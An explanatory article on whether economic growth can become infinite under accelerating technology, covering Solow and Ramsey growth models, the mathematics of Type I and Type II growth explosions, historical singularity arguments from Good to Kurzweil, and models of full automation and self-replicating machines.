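# Whether economic growth stays finite under accelerating technology: singularity models and long-run consumption

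## Steady growth and the choice between consuming and saving

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. Economists usually measure it per person, since the average person is no richer if output and population both double. Over long periods, most growth comes from better technology, meaning anything that lets the same workers and machines produce more. If technology keeps accelerating, output and consumption might still grow by a steady percentage each year. They might instead grow by an ever larger percentage while remaining finite at every date, which is called a Type I growth explosion. Or they might reach infinity at a finite date, which is called a Type II growth explosion, or finite-time singularity.

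Whether growth stays finite in a model depends on the model's assumptions about production and saving. The production assumptions determine how much extra output comes from more capital or better technology, and the saving assumptions determine how much of that output people consume and how much they invest in machines and buildings. Economists developed the standard assumptions for an economy that grows steadily, and models of accelerating growth change these assumptions one at a time.

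### The facts that the theory had to fit

The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that output per person in the United States has grown at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. His earlier survey, *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015), shows that output per person rose nearly 17-fold, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, measured in 2009 dollars. Growth averaged 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007, including 2.50 percent between 1950 and 1973 and 1.82 percent between 1973 and 1995. The Great Depression cut output per person by almost 20 percent in four years, but by 1939 the economy was passing its previous peak.

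In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed several "stylized facts" that he thought any theory of growth should start from. Output per worker and capital per worker grow at steady rates, while the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output, and the division of income between capital and labour show no long-run trend. Kaldor offered no systematic data for these claims. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, checked them against American and British figures since the Second World War and found that constant trends describe most of the data reasonably well. In the United States, capital was worth about 2.9 times annual output, its gross return was about 11 percent a year, and labour received about 68 percent of income in the corporate sector. Capital's share of income equals its return times the capital-output ratio (0.11 × 2.9 ≈ 0.32), so if any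 two of these are steady, the third must be too.

Herrendorf and colleagues also found departures from steady growth. Growth of output per worker has slowed in both Britain and the United States since the 1970s. Britain's capital-output ratio has risen, mainly because houses became more expensive. The American labour share, the part of income that workers receive as wages and benefits, has fallen since 1990.

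The labour share has since fallen much further. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts the official series for nonfarm business, which fell from 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* records another drop one quarter later. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Barr attributes part of it to changes in how income is assigned to labour and capital, though a downward trend remains after adjustment. The assumption of stable shares therefore fits the American economy fairly well for most of the twentieth century but poorly in the twenty-first, while the assumption of steady growth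 at around 2 percent has remained more accurate.

On a balanced growth path, output, consumption and capital all grow at the same constant rate. Such a path reproduces the Kaldor facts, and Herrendorf and colleagues report that economists still treat consistency with these facts as the minimum requirement for a credible growth model.

### Production and diminishing returns

A production function is a formula for the output that given inputs yield. The usual choice in growth theory is the Cobb-Douglas form:

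Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (buildings and equipment), L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and is the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more capital.

Doubling capital and labour together doubles output. With α at one third, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent, because the same workers are spread over twice as many machines. A second doubling raises output by another 26 percent but requires twice as many new machines as the first. Because of these diminishing returns to capital, saving and investment cannot keep an economy of this kind growing without technological progress.

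The exponent α also determines how income is divided between capital and labour. If firms compete, they pay for each input what its last unit adds to output. For capital that is α·Y/K per unit, so the owners of capital together receive α·Y and workers receive the rest. Capital's share of income is therefore α, however much capital the economy has built up. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) uses this property in its starting model. α is usually set to 1/3 because labour's share is near two thirds.

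Constant shares are special to this formula, and the reason lies in the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of using capital. Firms will shift towards capital, and ε is the percentage by which they raise the ratio of capital to labour. In the Cobb-Douglas case ε is exactly 1, so the change in quantities offsets the change in prices and each input keeps its share of spending. When ε is below 1 the inputs are complements, and when it is above 1 they are substitutes. A more general production function allows any value:

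Y = A·[a·K^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−a)·L^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

The weight a lies between 0 and 1, and as ε approaches 1 the formula turns into Cobb-Douglas with α = a. How much ε matters becomes clear when capital grows enormously and labour does not. Take an economy with one unit of each input and a = 1/3, so that capital starts with a third of income, and multiply its capital by 1,000 with technology unchanged:

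| Elasticity of substitution (ε) | Output is multiplied by | Capital's share of income afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | under 0.1 percent |
| 1 | 10 | 33 percent |
| 2 | 126 | 94 percent |

In the top row, output is close to its maximum. Further capital adds almost nothing because the fixed supply of labour limits production. Aghion and colleagues attribute the collapse in capital's share to falling prices. What capital produces becomes plentiful and cheap, and with ε below 1, buyers do not increase their purchases enough to offset the lower price.

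### Why output per person grows at g/(1 − α)

Capital comes from saving. The simplest assumption about saving, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan both adopted in 1956, is that people save a fixed share of output. Swan (1956), in *Economic Growth and Capital Accumulation*, writes the amount saved as sY, with s a given ratio, and supposes that all of it finds its way into productive investment. If a share δ of the capital stock wears out each year, then

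growth rate of K = s·(Y/K) − δ.

The Cobb-Douglas function supplies a second equation. Write g for the growth rate of technology and n for the growth rate of population, and let the number of workers rise in step with population. Then

growth rate of Y = g + α·(growth rate of K) + (1 − α)·n.

Suppose capital is growing faster than output. The ratio Y/K then falls, each unit of capital brings forth less new saving, and by the first equation capital growth slows. If capital is growing more slowly than output, Y/K rises and capital growth picks up. Either way the economy moves towards a state in which the two grow at the same rate. Setting the two growth rates equal in the second equation and solving gives growth in total output of g/(1 − α) + n. Subtracting population growth leaves

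growth of output per person = g/(1 − α).

With α = 1/3 and technology improving by 1.33 percent a year, output per person grows by 1.33/(2/3), or 2 percent. Better technology raises output directly by 1.33 percent. Since people save a constant share of that extra output, capital also rises by 1.33 percent, which adds another 0.44 percent to output. This supports more capital, which adds 0.15 percent, and so on, for a total of 2 percent.

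American data fit this reading fairly closely. Output per hour in private business grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year between 1948 and 2013, and Jones divides this growth into its sources. A rising capital-output ratio contributed only 0.1 percentage points and a more skilled workforce 0.3. Technology contributed 2.0 points, including the capital accumulation it brings about, so at α = 1/3 it corresponds to a g of about 1.33 percent. However, Jones's technology term is a residual, the growth left after accounting for capital and labour, so it includes the effects of changes in how well an economy allocates its resources as well as advances in knowledge.

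The saving rate does not appear in the growth formula, but it affects how rich people are along the path. If output per person grows at 2 percent a year, population grows at 1 percent and capital depreciates at 5 percent, an economy that saves 20 percent of its output ends up with capital worth 2.5 years of output (0.20/0.08). One that saves 40 percent ends up with 5 years' worth, and its output per person is permanently about 41 percent higher. If an economy raises its saving rate from 20 to 40 percent, its output per person grows faster than 2 percent during the transition, then returns to 2 percent growth.

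The multiplier 1/(1 − α) rises steeply with α. It is 1.5 when α is one third, 2 when α is one half and 10 when α is 0.9. At α = 1 the formula breaks down, because capital no longer has diminishing returns and can sustain growth by itself, as in the AK model.

### Saving as a choice

A fixed saving rate is a convenient assumption, but people may want to save a different amount if they expect to be much richer or can earn more on their savings. The British mathematician Frank Ramsey modelled saving as a choice in 1928, and David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans gave the model its modern form in 1965. *The Ramsey model* (Groth, 2014) describes a family that plans over an infinite future, cares about its descendants and correctly foresees wages and interest rates. The family weighs the pleasure of consuming now against what it could consume later if it invested the same resources.

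That comparison needs a measure of how much consumption is worth. Let c be consumption per person. The standard utility function is

u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1 − η),

with the natural logarithm of c taking its place when η = 1. The value of a little extra consumption, marginal utility, is then c^(−η). It falls as people get richer, and η sets how fast. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when η is 1, a quarter as much when η is 2 and an eighth as much when η is 3. People with a high η dislike having much less in one year than in another, so they try to keep consumption smooth. The inverse, 1/η, is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), which measures how readily people postpone consumption when the return on saving rises.

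People also discount the future as such. At a rate of time preference ρ, utility a year from now counts for about ρ less than the same utility today. Now let someone give up one unit of consumption, invest it for a short time Δ at a yearly return r, and consume the proceeds. The cost is today's marginal utility. The gain is 1 + rΔ units of consumption, each worth the later marginal utility, reduced by the factor 1 − ρΔ for impatience. If the gain were larger than the cost the person should save more, and if it were smaller, less. The best plan makes them equal at every moment, and they can be equal only if marginal utility falls at the rate r − ρ. Since marginal utility is c^(−η), it falls at η times the growth rate of consumption. Putting the two together gives the Euler equation:

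growth rate of consumption = (r − ρ)/η

Consumption per person grows when the return on saving exceeds people's impatience. For a given gap between the two, it grows faster the more willing people are to wait.

With a return of 5 percent, a ρ of 1 percent and an η of 2, consumption grows at (5 − 1)/2, or 2 percent a year. After a year of growth at that rate, an extra unit of consumption is worth about 4 percent less, which offsets the 4 percentage points by which the return exceeds impatience. If the return rose to 7 percent, consumption growth would rise to 3 percent. With an η of 1, the same rise in the return would increase growth from 4 percent to 6 percent. The Euler equation gives only the growth rate of consumption, while the level depends on the family's wealth and all the wages it expects to earn.

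Groth uses the same numbers in the opposite direction. For a single family the return is given and consumption growth follows from it. For the economy as a whole, technology fixes long-run growth at 2 percent, and the return has to adjust until families are content with consumption that grows at that rate:

r = ρ + η·(growth of consumption per person) = 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 percent.

The capital stock adjusts to bring the return to its steady level. If the return is higher than that, people save more, capital accumulates, and diminishing returns push the return back down. With α = 1/3 and 5 percent depreciation, a 5 percent net return requires capital worth about 3.3 years of output. If population grows by 1 percent a year, as in Groth's example, maintaining that ratio requires a saving rate of about 27 percent. The saving rate is therefore constant on the balanced growth path, as in Solow and Swan,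 but here it follows from people's preferences. If η rises to 3, the return settles at 7 percent and the saving rate at about 22 percent, while growth stays at 2 percent. In steady growth, the EIS therefore affects the interest rate and the amount of capital but not the long-run growth rate.

The return must also exceed the growth rate of total output, which is 3 percent in this example. Otherwise the present value of future wages would be infinite for a family, and the family would increase its consumption at once.

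### Why η has to be constant

The theory of saving does not require η to be the same for the poor and the rich. The Euler equation holds for any utility function, with η measuring how fast marginal utility falls at the current level of consumption. But the Kaldor facts combine a steady return with steady growth. As Groth points out, if r and ρ are constant while consumption keeps rising, the growth rate (r − ρ)/η can stay constant only if η does not change with consumption. Economists thus adopt a constant η because it permits balanced growth. This argument does not draw on direct study of how people value very different levels of consumption, and the experience behind it covers a limited range, about a 17-fold rise in American output per person since 1870.

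Other utility functions give quite different consumption paths at the same constant return. If people must first cover a minimum need and get utility only from the logarithm of what they consume beyond it, η falls as consumption grows. With r − ρ at 4 percent, η is 2 at twice the minimum and consumption grows by 2 percent a year. At ten times the minimum, η is 1.1 and growth is 3.6 percent. If instead each additional unit of consumption lowers marginal utility by the same percentage, η rises in proportion to consumption. Growth that begins at 2 percent then falls to 1 percent once consumption has doubled and to half a percent once it has doubled again.

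## When accelerating growth becomes infinite, and when it does not

On a balanced growth path, technology improves at a constant rate g. But better technology may also speed up further improvement, as when better computers help engineers design their successors. The growth rate then rises with the technology level A. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date, while in Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Even fast exponential growth is neither type, because its rate is constant. An economy whose growth rate climbed from 2 to 30 percent a year and then stayed there would also be neither, although its output would then double every two to three years.

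These definitions concern output, while the equations below mostly describe technology, A. For given capital and labour, the Cobb-Douglas function makes output proportional to A, so an infinite A means infinite output. Output can also accelerate when technology does not. Aghion and colleagues find that steady technical progress leads to a Type I explosion once machines do all the production of goods, and that a Type II explosion occurs once machines do all the research.

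### When the growth rate depends on the technology level

A single equation covers slowing, steady and explosive growth:

dA/dt = a·A^p

Suppose technology, A, grows according to dA/dt = a·A^p, where dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per year and a is a positive constant. If A is 1 percent higher, the yearly rise is about p percent larger. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, g = a·A^(p−1). With fixed research inputs, economists usually expect p to be below 1, because ideas become harder to find as technology advances. A p above 1 generally requires research effort to grow along with technology.

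When p equals 1, the growth rate is always a, and A grows exponentially. When p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. Writing A₀ and g₀ for the starting level and growth rate, the solution is

A(t) = A₀·[1 + (1−p)·g₀·t]^(1/(1−p)).

With p = 0, A rises by the same amount every year. With p = 0.5 and initial growth of 2 percent a year, growth slows to 1 percent after a century, by which time A has quadrupled. Constant exponential growth at 2 percent would have multiplied it by 7.4. In both cases A rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

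When p is above 1, growth accelerates. Since g is proportional to A^(p−1), it grows p − 1 times as fast as A does, so dg/dt = (p−1)·g². It follows that 1/g falls by exactly p − 1 each year:

1/g(t) = 1/g₀ − (p−1)·t

The right-hand side reaches zero, and the growth rate becomes infinite, at the date

t* = 1/[(p−1)·g₀].

The level becomes infinite at the same moment, t*, because A(t) = A₀·(1 − t/t*)^(−1/(p−1)). Mathematicians call this path hyperbolic growth and call t* its singularity, or blow-up date.

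A can pass every finite level before a fixed date because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. If growth starts at 2 percent and p = 1.5, the first doubling takes 29.3 years, the second 20.7 and the third 14.6, each about 71 percent as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 100 years, which matches the formula, 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100. The date is very sensitive to p. With the same starting growth rate, the blow-up comes after 50 years if p is 2, after 500 years if p is 1.1 and after 5,000 years if p is 1.01.

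### A test for any growth equation

The yearly rise in A need not follow a power law. Suppose that dA/dt = f(A), where f is any function that stays positive. Raising technology by a small amount dA then takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If the integral is finite, A reaches infinity at that date. If the integral is infinite, A eventually passes every finite level but never becomes infinite. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) applies this test to AI systems that improve themselves. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from the same test and studies what happens when AI systems help to build better AI systems.

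Among power laws, every p above 1 produces a singularity, so any acceleration at all ends in infinity. Ord stresses that this is a peculiarity of power laws. Consider

dA/dt = k·A·log A,

with A starting above 1 and log standing for the natural logarithm. The growth rate is k·log A, which rises without limit as A does. But log A itself grows at the constant rate k, so log A is exponential in time and A is the exponential of an exponential:

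A(t) = A₀^(e^(kt))

This is double-exponential growth. It accelerates forever but stays finite at every date, so it is a Type I explosion. The integral test gives the same result, because substituting u = log A turns the integral into ∫ du/(k·u), or (log u)/k, which increases without limit.

Ord tabulates many such functions, including these:

| Yearly rise in A is proportional to | Path of A | Infinite at a finite date? |
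|---|---|---|
| √A | Square of time | No |
| A | Exponential | No |
| A·log A | Double exponential | No |
| A·log A·log(log A) | Triple exponential | No |
| A·(log A)² | Exponential of 1/(t* − t) | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | Yes |

Ord shows that whether f is convex does not determine whether technology, A, reaches infinity at a finite date. Convexity means that each extra unit of technology adds more to yearly progress than the unit before. The function A·log A is convex everywhere but never produces a singularity. A function with a flat stretch in the middle is not convex, yet A can still reach infinity at a finite date because crossing the flat stretch takes only a finite number of years.

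The functions that give a Type I explosion all lie in a narrow range, steeper than A but less steep than A^p for any p above 1. Ord thinks one of them could arise naturally if the number of AI researchers is A and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A, because researchers learn from one another. He concedes that duplicating work or running out of easy ideas could easily push growth out of this range.

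### Two paths that start at 2 percent

The two types can look alike for a very long time. Both paths in the table below start at a level of 1 and a growth rate of 2 percent. One follows the power law with p = 1.5. On the other, the growth rate rises by 2 percent a year, to 2.04 percent after one year, which gives A(t) = exp(e^(0.02t) − 1). All rates compound continuously.

| Year | Level, p = 1.5 | Growth rate | Level, growth rate rising 2 percent a year | Growth rate |
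|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.8 | 2.7% | 1.9 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 4 | 4% | 5.6 | 5.4% |
| 75 | 16 | 8% | 33 | 9% |
| 90 | 100 | 20% | 156 | 12% |
| 99 | 10,000 | 200% | 514 | 14% |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | 595 | 15% |

The path that stays finite is ahead until the power-law path overtakes it in year 94. In year 50 it has both the higher level and the higher growth rate, so an economist comparing the two then would probably pick it as the more explosive. The power-law path becomes infinite in year 100, while the finite path reaches about 2 × 10²³ in year 200.

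Rising growth rates therefore do not prove that a singularity is approaching. Ord describes a quantity that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, the quantity would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never become infinite. More precise measurement would not settle whether a singularity is coming, because the integral depends on f at all levels up to infinity, while data cover only the levels already reached. Ord still counts strongly increasing returns over the measured range as limited evidence for a singularity.

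Random shocks make hyperbolic growth harder to predict and to recognize. Kendiukhov simulated hyperbolic growth with shocks that could raise or lower the level. Growth took off anywhere from about 25 to 200 periods after the start, and in some runs it did not take off at all. Strong shocks also made hyperbolic growth look exponential.

### What Good, Solomonoff, Vinge and Kurzweil meant

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so would leave human intelligence far behind. Good did not specify how quickly each machine would produce its successor, so his argument fits either type.

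In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) modelled growth in the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. He assumed that a steady budget buys machines that work as computer scientists, and that computing power per dollar grows at a rate proportional to the total number of computer scientists. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years with the human community alone and every two years once machines have doubled that community. The yearly increase in the number of computer scientists then depends on the square of that number, which corresponds to p = 2. In his favoured case, the number becomes infinite about 11 years after the machines become affordable in bulk. Although his equations are Type II, he did not forecast infinite growth. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high" and predicted growth by a factor of at least 100 over those 11 years.

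The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected intelligent machines to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". Aghion and colleagues read this as a Type II prediction. But shrinking intervals lead to a singularity only if their total is finite. Intervals of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, continued in the same way, add up to 2 years, whereas intervals of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, continued in the same way, have no finite total. Vinge gave no equation, so his text does not show which type of growth he predicted.

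In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that knowledge raises computer speed exponentially and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed. Speed then follows the power law with p = 2 and becomes infinite. In a sequel, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec found that any exponent above 1 leads to a singularity, while a yearly rise of A·(1 + log A) does not. The finite path in the table above follows that last equation, with time measured in units of 50 years.

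The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast a singularity around 2045 but did not mean that any quantity would become infinite. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) shows that every power above 1 makes knowledge infinite at a finite date. He rejects such equations because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He prefers the same A·(1 + log A) form as Moravec, reasoning that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of its size. This form produces a Type I explosion, as Aghion and colleagues also conclude.

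Kurzweil's other derivation of double-exponential growth is less secure because it assumes that the resources spent on computing grow exponentially regardless of knowledge. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, objects that better technology would presumably enlarge the economy that pays for the computers. If resources increase with knowledge at all, the combined exponent exceeds 1 and the model again produces a finite-time singularity.

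### Where the equations stop applying

Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations" as the predicted date of the infinity approaches. Most later writers agree. Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" and notes that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible.

Sandberg discusses a 2007 argument by Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen that equations with a singularity should be ruled out from the start. They required knowledge to stay finite at all future dates and to be above zero at all past ones. Under a power law with p above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, and with p below 1 it must have started from zero at a finite date in the past, so only p = 1, exponential growth, meets both requirements. Sandberg replies that a simple model of a complicated process need not hold for all time.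 Physicists successfully use Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity away from the singularities those theories contain.

Sandberg's reply is more convincing, since the argument for p = 1 would rule out a model because of how it behaves at dates when nobody expects it to apply. Ord adds that a hyperbolic equation that is accurate only briefly can still cover an enormous range of capability, because most of the increase happens just before the blow-up date. On this reading, something the equation omits must take over before t*. We cannot tell from the equation what will take over, or how high A will be when it does.

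Occasionally a quantity becomes infinite only because of how it is measured. If a machine stops making errors, the average time between its errors becomes infinite, but its reliability rises only to 100 percent.

The equations above omit the time that each round of improvement takes. In them, a better technology speeds up progress the instant it appears, but engineers have to design, build and test each new machine before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so A cannot become infinite. Even with p = 2, which gives a singularity in continuous time, growth is only double-exponential when the rounds have a fixed length.

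A singularity thus requires generation times to shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. The gain per round hardly matters by comparison. If round n lasts 1/n^1.01, a gain of just 1/n in that round is enough for A to reach infinity at a finite date, but if it lasts 1/n, A stays finite at every date, even if each round multiplies it by a huge and growing factor. Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Rounds of AI improvement range from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a new way of making chips, and he expects the fastest kinds to run out of improvements if the slow ones make no progress.

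Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a matching result for equations in continuous time in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. If each improvement joins the research effort only after a fixed delay, however short, there is no singularity. In their example with a three-month delay, the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months, so a Type II explosion becomes a Type I explosion. The proof assumes that all of the feedback passes through the delay, so it does not cover systems in which some of the feedback is immediate.

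### A probability distribution for the blow-up date

The formula for t* gives a single date, but discoveries come at irregular times. Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random, but more often as technology gets better. Each improvement multiplies A. Chance does not change the threshold in this model. A singularity is certain if p is above 1 and impossible otherwise. Unlike Kendiukhov's simulations, the model has no random setbacks.

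Chance affects the date of the blow-up. Li and colleagues take their illustrative values from a 2026 working paper on automated AI research, with p = 1.39 and software quality that initially doubles every 4.5 months. With these values, the formula gives a blow-up after 16.65 months. If each improvement raises A by just 1 percent, the random date has a mean of 16.7 months and falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months with 90 percent probability. If each improvement doubles A, the mean is 19.0 months and the 90 percent range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. With tenfold improvements, that range is 6.9 to 57.0 months. As the blow-up approaches, the uncertainty about its date shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining.

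Li and colleagues also calculate how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth with an error rate of at most 5 percent. They make the task easy by assuming that the observer sees every improvement and knows both the initial pace and how fast it would accelerate. When improvements are 1 percent each, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about 10 months before the blow-up. When each improvement doubles A, the observer needs only nine, but they take 17.3 months on average and leave less than two months.

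These figures treat p as known, and uncertainty about p has a larger effect. Since t* is 1/[(p−1)·g₀], a p barely above 1 puts the singularity very far away. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a probability distribution for p that gives a 74 percent chance of a singularity. If one occurs, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15 percent chance that it takes more than five years and a 7 percent chance that it takes more than ten. The average wait is infinite because values of p just above 1 imply arbitrarily long waits. Li and colleagues present all these dates as illustrations of the mathematics rather than forecasts.

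## Growth when machines do all the work of production

Capital has diminishing returns in the Solow model because people cannot manufacture more workers to go with the extra machines. If machines could do everything that workers do, the economy could build its own workforce. A second factory with a second set of robots would then produce as much as the first. The exponent α becomes 1, and

Y = AK.

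In this AK model, A is the annual output of one unit of capital. Machines are part of that output, so Trammell and Korinek's survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025) interprets A as the number of machines that a machine can build per year.

People can go on working in such an economy. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, production needs equipment and work, and either people or robots can do the work:

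Y = A·E^α·(L + θR)^(1−α)

Here E is equipment, R is robot capital, and each unit of R does the work of θ people. While wages are low, firms build no robots because they would cost more than they earn. Technology gradually raises wages, and robots become worth building once capital per worker exceeds α/[(1−α)θ]. From then on, firms add equipment and robots in fixed proportions, and output is proportional to K + L/θ. The labour term stays constant while K grows, so production approaches the AK form. Full automation can therefore arrive even if robots never become cheaper or more capable, because rising wages eventually make them profitable as long as machines that can do all work are possible at some cost.

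### Growth with a constant saving rate

Capital grows at s·(Y/K) − δ, as in the Solow model, but Y/K is now A and no longer falls as capital accumulates. With A fixed, capital and output both grow at sA − δ forever, so a higher saving rate raises growth permanently. If A is 0.4 and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, an economy that saves 20 percent of its output grows by 3 percent a year, and one that saves 40 percent grows by 11 percent.

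If technology also improves at rate g, then

growth rate of Y = g + sA − δ.

Aghion and colleagues derive their Type I explosion from this equation, leaving out depreciation. Since A grows exponentially, the growth rate of output rises without limit. Output itself follows

Y(t) = Y₀·exp[(g − δ)t + (sA₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)],

which is double-exponential and finite at every date.

An economy with a constant population, a g of 1 percent, a saving rate of 20 percent and 5 percent depreciation shows how quickly this happens. With α at one third, it grows by 1.5 percent a year, and its yearly output is 0.325 times its capital stock. If machines then take over all the work with no loss of output per unit of capital, growth at first rises only to 2.5 percent. Capital was already growing by 1.5 percent a year, and all of that growth now adds to output growth, instead of a third of it.

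| Years after full automation | Output without automation | Output with full automation | Growth rate with full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.3% |
| 50 | 2.1 | 9.2 | 6.7% |
| 75 | 3.1 | 71 | 9.8% |
| 100 | 4.5 | 1,300 | 13.7% |

Growth reaches 30 percent a year only after 165 years. If technology stopped improving on the day of automation, growth would stay at its earlier rate of 1.5 percent. The acceleration in this example therefore comes from rising A, and automation matters because it stops diminishing returns from cancelling the effect of that rise. With a higher starting value of A, fast growth comes much sooner. If a machine could produce its own worth in a year (A = 1), growth would start at 16 percent and reach 29 percent after 50 years.

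The example holds the saving rate constant, although people may save more or less as returns rise. It also takes g as given, which would be a poor assumption if machines did the research too.

### How fast machines could copy themselves

The initial speed of growth depends on how cheap the machines are. When robots first become profitable in Trammell and Korinek's example, an extra unit of capital adds only α times the average output per unit, or about 0.108 a year in the economy above. At a saving rate of 20 percent, a unit of capital would produce 0.022 units of new capital a year while 0.05 units wore out. An economy of such machines could not sustain itself until its output per unit of capital had more than doubled.

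Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate how cheap an artificial worker must be for output to grow by 30 percent a year with technology held fixed. They find that it must cost no more than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of output saved. From the price of computing in 2023, and an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, they put the cost at about $15,000. The economy would then need to save 20 percent of its output, or 40 percent if capital wears out at 30 percent a year. But the estimate for the brain is very uncertain. At 10^16 operations per second, the worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save its entire output. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

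Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculates growth from industry data instead of guessing at a single value of A. His paper *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaces workers with robots and computer chips, then computes the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. With no new technology, output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. If half of output goes to consumption, output doubles every 20 months. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, likewise conclude that automated factories could replicate themselves about once a year with current physical technology.

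Much of the difference from the table above comes from saving. Binder notes that people now consume about four fifths of what they produce, because extra factories would have no one to staff them. His one-year doubling time assumes the maximum growth rate, which leaves almost nothing for consumption, in an economy that already has its automated factories. He expects the first doubling to take several years for total production and about four years for electricity generation.

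Robot production is still growing much more slowly than this. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, it doubles about every three years on average. The supply of precision gears limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output, and production cannot grow much faster than its current trend until new factories open.

Consumption may also grow more slowly than machinery. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build machines unaided, but making consumer goods still takes both capital and labor, combined in a Cobb-Douglas production function. Consumption then grows at α times the growth rate of capital, where α is the exponent on capital. If α is one third and the capital stock grows by 30 percent a year, consumption grows by 10 percent a year.

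### When machines are imperfect substitutes for people

Machines need not be perfect substitutes for people to sustain growth. In the more general production function with elasticity of substitution ε and capital weight a, output per unit of capital falls as capital becomes plentiful relative to labour. If ε is 1 or less, it falls towards zero. If ε is above 1, it never falls below

A·a^(ε/(ε−1)).

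Capital accumulation can therefore drive growth forever, even with A fixed, if the saving rate times this minimum exceeds the depreciation rate. This condition is hard to meet. With a at one third and ε at 2, the minimum is A/9. If the economy starts with one unit each of capital and labour and A is 0.325, the minimum is 0.036. This is below the depreciation rate of 5 percent, so growth would stop even if people saved all their income. If ε were 5 and A stayed the same, growth could continue forever with a saving rate above 61 percent. If ε were 2 and A were 3, the saving rate would have to exceed 15 percent.

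The minimum rises as technology improves, so any constant saving rate eventually becomes high enough. Capital's share of income approaches 100 percent, and growth accelerates as in the AK model. Trammell and Korinek judge that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (ε) is at most 1 today, so AI would have to change how production works before this case applied.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist Nordhaus (2017) applies the same reasoning to computing. His model has two inputs. Information capital, such as computers and software, becomes more productive at a fast, constant rate h. The other input, which he calls labour, covers everything else and grows slowly or not at all. Everything then depends on how easily information can replace the other inputs:

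- If ε is below 1, computing becomes so cheap that its share of income falls towards zero. Growth in output per person also falls to zero, however fast computers improve.
- If ε is exactly 1, output per person grows at the constant rate αh/(1 − α). With h at 10 percent and information capital earning a third of income, that is 5 percent a year.
- If ε is above 1, information capital's share rises towards 100 percent and output growth approaches h + s·(Y/K) − δ. Since Y/K itself grows at rate h, growth accelerates without limit.

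Nordhaus simulated the last case with constant labour, an h of 10 percent and an ε of only 1.25. Growth stayed moderate for decades while capital's share rose, then shot up after about 70 years. Wage growth reached 200 percent a year in year 80. Wages rose even as workers' share of income shrank towards zero, because the growing capital stock made each worker more productive. If people and machines were perfect substitutes, extra capital would not raise wages at all. Nordhaus calls the outcome a singularity, but because h is constant, output remains finite at every date and the explosion is Type I.

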